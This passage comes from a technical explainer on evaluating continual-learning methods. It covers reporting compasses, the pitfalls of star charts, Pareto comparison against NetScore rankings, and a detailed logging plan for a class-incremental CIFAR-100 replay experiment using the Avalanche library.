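Mundt and colleagues filled in the compass for five methods whose papers all used similar image data, such as MNIST and CIFAR. One, FedWeIT, learns across many devices and is designed to limit communication, parameters and memory. Another, OSAKA, updates online and may encounter classes it has never seen. A table of forgetting scores would list both methods without showing that they solve different problems.

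A full compass does not mean a better method or even a better report. Communication costs, for instance, are irrelevant to a method that runs on one machine. A missing mark may mean that the method cannot do something or that nobody has tested it. Mundt and colleagues warn against filling such gaps by guessing. Surveys had suggested that several methods might work without task information, but some of them failed when researchers tested them that way.

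The marks in the ring show only that a paper reported a measure, not the result. A reader can't tell from them that one method forgot twice as much as another, or that two papers timed different steps. The ring also has no separate item for intransigence or for drops in accuracy between tests. The compass helps readers decide which results are comparable, but papers still have to report the results in full.

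Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues plotted their seven criteria on a star-shaped chart and treated a larger area as a better score. Such charts can mislead because the area depends on the order of the axes. On a chart with four axes, a method that scores 1, 1, 0 and 0 covers a triangle, while one that scores 1, 0, 1 and 0 covers no area, although both average 0.5.

### Pareto comparison

A Pareto comparison uses the results themselves but needs no weights. It excludes a method if another does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one, as on Shenfeld and colleagues' Pareto frontier.

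Trinci and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results cover ten methods, including two baselines. No method beats joint training, SimpleCIL or RanPAC on both final accuracy and training energy. Joint training is the most accurate, SimpleCIL uses the least energy, and RanPAC beats the other seven methods on both measures. Energy NetScore ranks one of those seven, EASE, third, ahead of joint training, even though someone who cares only about accuracy and training energy has no reason to choose EASE over RanPAC.

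Harun and colleagues give complete figures for eight methods on ImageNet-1K. Four of these (joint training, WA, REMIND and DER without pruning) have no rival that is at least as good on accuracy, parameters, updates and memory and better on at least one. BiC does have such a rival, since REMIND has the same number of parameters but is more accurate and uses fewer updates and less memory. NetScore nevertheless ranks BiC (24.97) above DER (22.68), so a shortlist based on NetScore could drop DER, the most accurate continual learner, and keep BiC, which has no advantage over REMIND.

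The choice of measures still matters. If we leave out parameters and storage, only joint training and REMIND remain, because joint training is more accurate than both WA and DER and needs fewer updates.

Adding measures makes it harder to rule methods out, since each measure gives a method another chance to beat the others. On the seven criteria of the CL score, none of the five methods can be ruled out. Naive fine-tuning remains only because its computational efficiency is 0.4492, compared with 0.4429 for LwF. LwF equals or beats it on every other criterion, so treating that small difference as a tie would rule out naive fine-tuning. A network that never learns would also remain, because it uses the fewest resources, so researchers still need to set a minimum accuracy.

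### A log for one experiment

Readers who have the full record of an experiment can calculate a combined score with any weights, but they can't recover the record from the score alone. *Avalanche* provides many of the measurements such a record needs. The newest version of the library listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of avalanche-lib* is 0.6.0, which Snyk's *avalanche-lib* page dates to 29 October 2024.

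Take class-incremental CIFAR-100 in ten groups of ten classes. A replay method trains on each group for 1,000 updates, with 100 new images per update and, after the first group, 100 stored ones. Its log could look like this:

| When | What to record | Tools in Avalanche |
|---|---|---|
| At selected updates | Test accuracy and loss on every group so far | Periodic evaluation |
| After each experience | Test accuracy and loss on all ten groups; output probabilities; stored data; a copy of the model | `accuracy_metrics`, `loss_metrics`, `confusion_matrix_metrics`, `disk_usage_metrics` |
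| For the whole run | Training time, operations, peak memory, energy, settings, tuning runs, class order, random seed, hardware and software versions | `timing_metrics`, `MAC_metrics`, `ram_usage_metrics`, `gpu_usage_metrics` |

When testing per update, most of the tests belong just after a change of group, where the stability gap appears. One possible schedule is to test after each of the first 20 updates, then every 20 updates up to the 100th, and every 100 after that, for 33 tests per group. With 1,000 test images for each group seen so far, this adds roughly a third to the computation used for training.

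Avalanche 0.2.0 and later can run tests after a set number of updates. These tests run at regular intervals, so an uneven schedule needs a short plugin. Ecosyste.ms also lists code built on Avalanche that adds a testing phase after training updates, for measures such as min-ACC and windowed forgetting. Avalanche's built-in minibatch accuracy can't replace these tests, because it is measured on the current training batch rather than on old test sets.

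Testing on all ten groups after each experience fills in the accuracy matrix one row at a time. Avalanche 0.4.0 added metrics for the matrix and for cumulative accuracy. Saving the whole matrix is safer than relying on ready-made summaries, because their definitions vary. For example, GitHub user michelaproietti found in *Forward transfer not showing for all future experiences* that after the first of five experiences, Avalanche's forward transfer metric gave a value only for the second. That fits Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's definition, but the 2018 formula needs values for every later experience.

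Average accuracy over the test stream also needs careful interpretation, because the stream can include tasks the network has not yet learned. After its first task, learner A would average 39 per cent over all three tasks but score 90 per cent on the one it had learned.

Storing the probabilities for all 10,000 test images takes about 4 MB per experience, or 40 MB for the sequence. A researcher can later use them to calculate the rank of the true class, or accuracy when the network chooses only among the first ten classes. The researcher can also use the saved models to add linear probes or few-shot retraining.

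Avalanche's commands for training and testing a model return only the latest value of each metric. *Evaluation*, a tutorial from ContinualAI, the organisation that maintains Avalanche, explains that `get_all_metrics()` returns the full curves if `collect_all` is left at its default of true.

The log for each run should include the Avalanche version, because the same method name can refer to different code. Version 0.2.1 fixed a critical bug in EWC, version 0.3.0 fixed another in how EWC calculates importance, and version 0.5.0 included a major fix to BiC. The tutorial lists no energy metric, so measuring energy requires a separate tool or a meter at the wall socket. A second run without tests gives a more accurate training time. The storage total should include the current group's 5,000 images as well as the replay memory.

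Avalanche includes five baselines worth running: naive fine-tuning, joint training once at the end, joint training after every experience, plain replay with the same total computation, and GDumb with the same memory. A sixth baseline, a new network trained on each group alone, is the comparison for forward transfer.

Harun and colleagues recommend testing every method on several data orders. With five class orders, the method and its six baselines take 35 runs.
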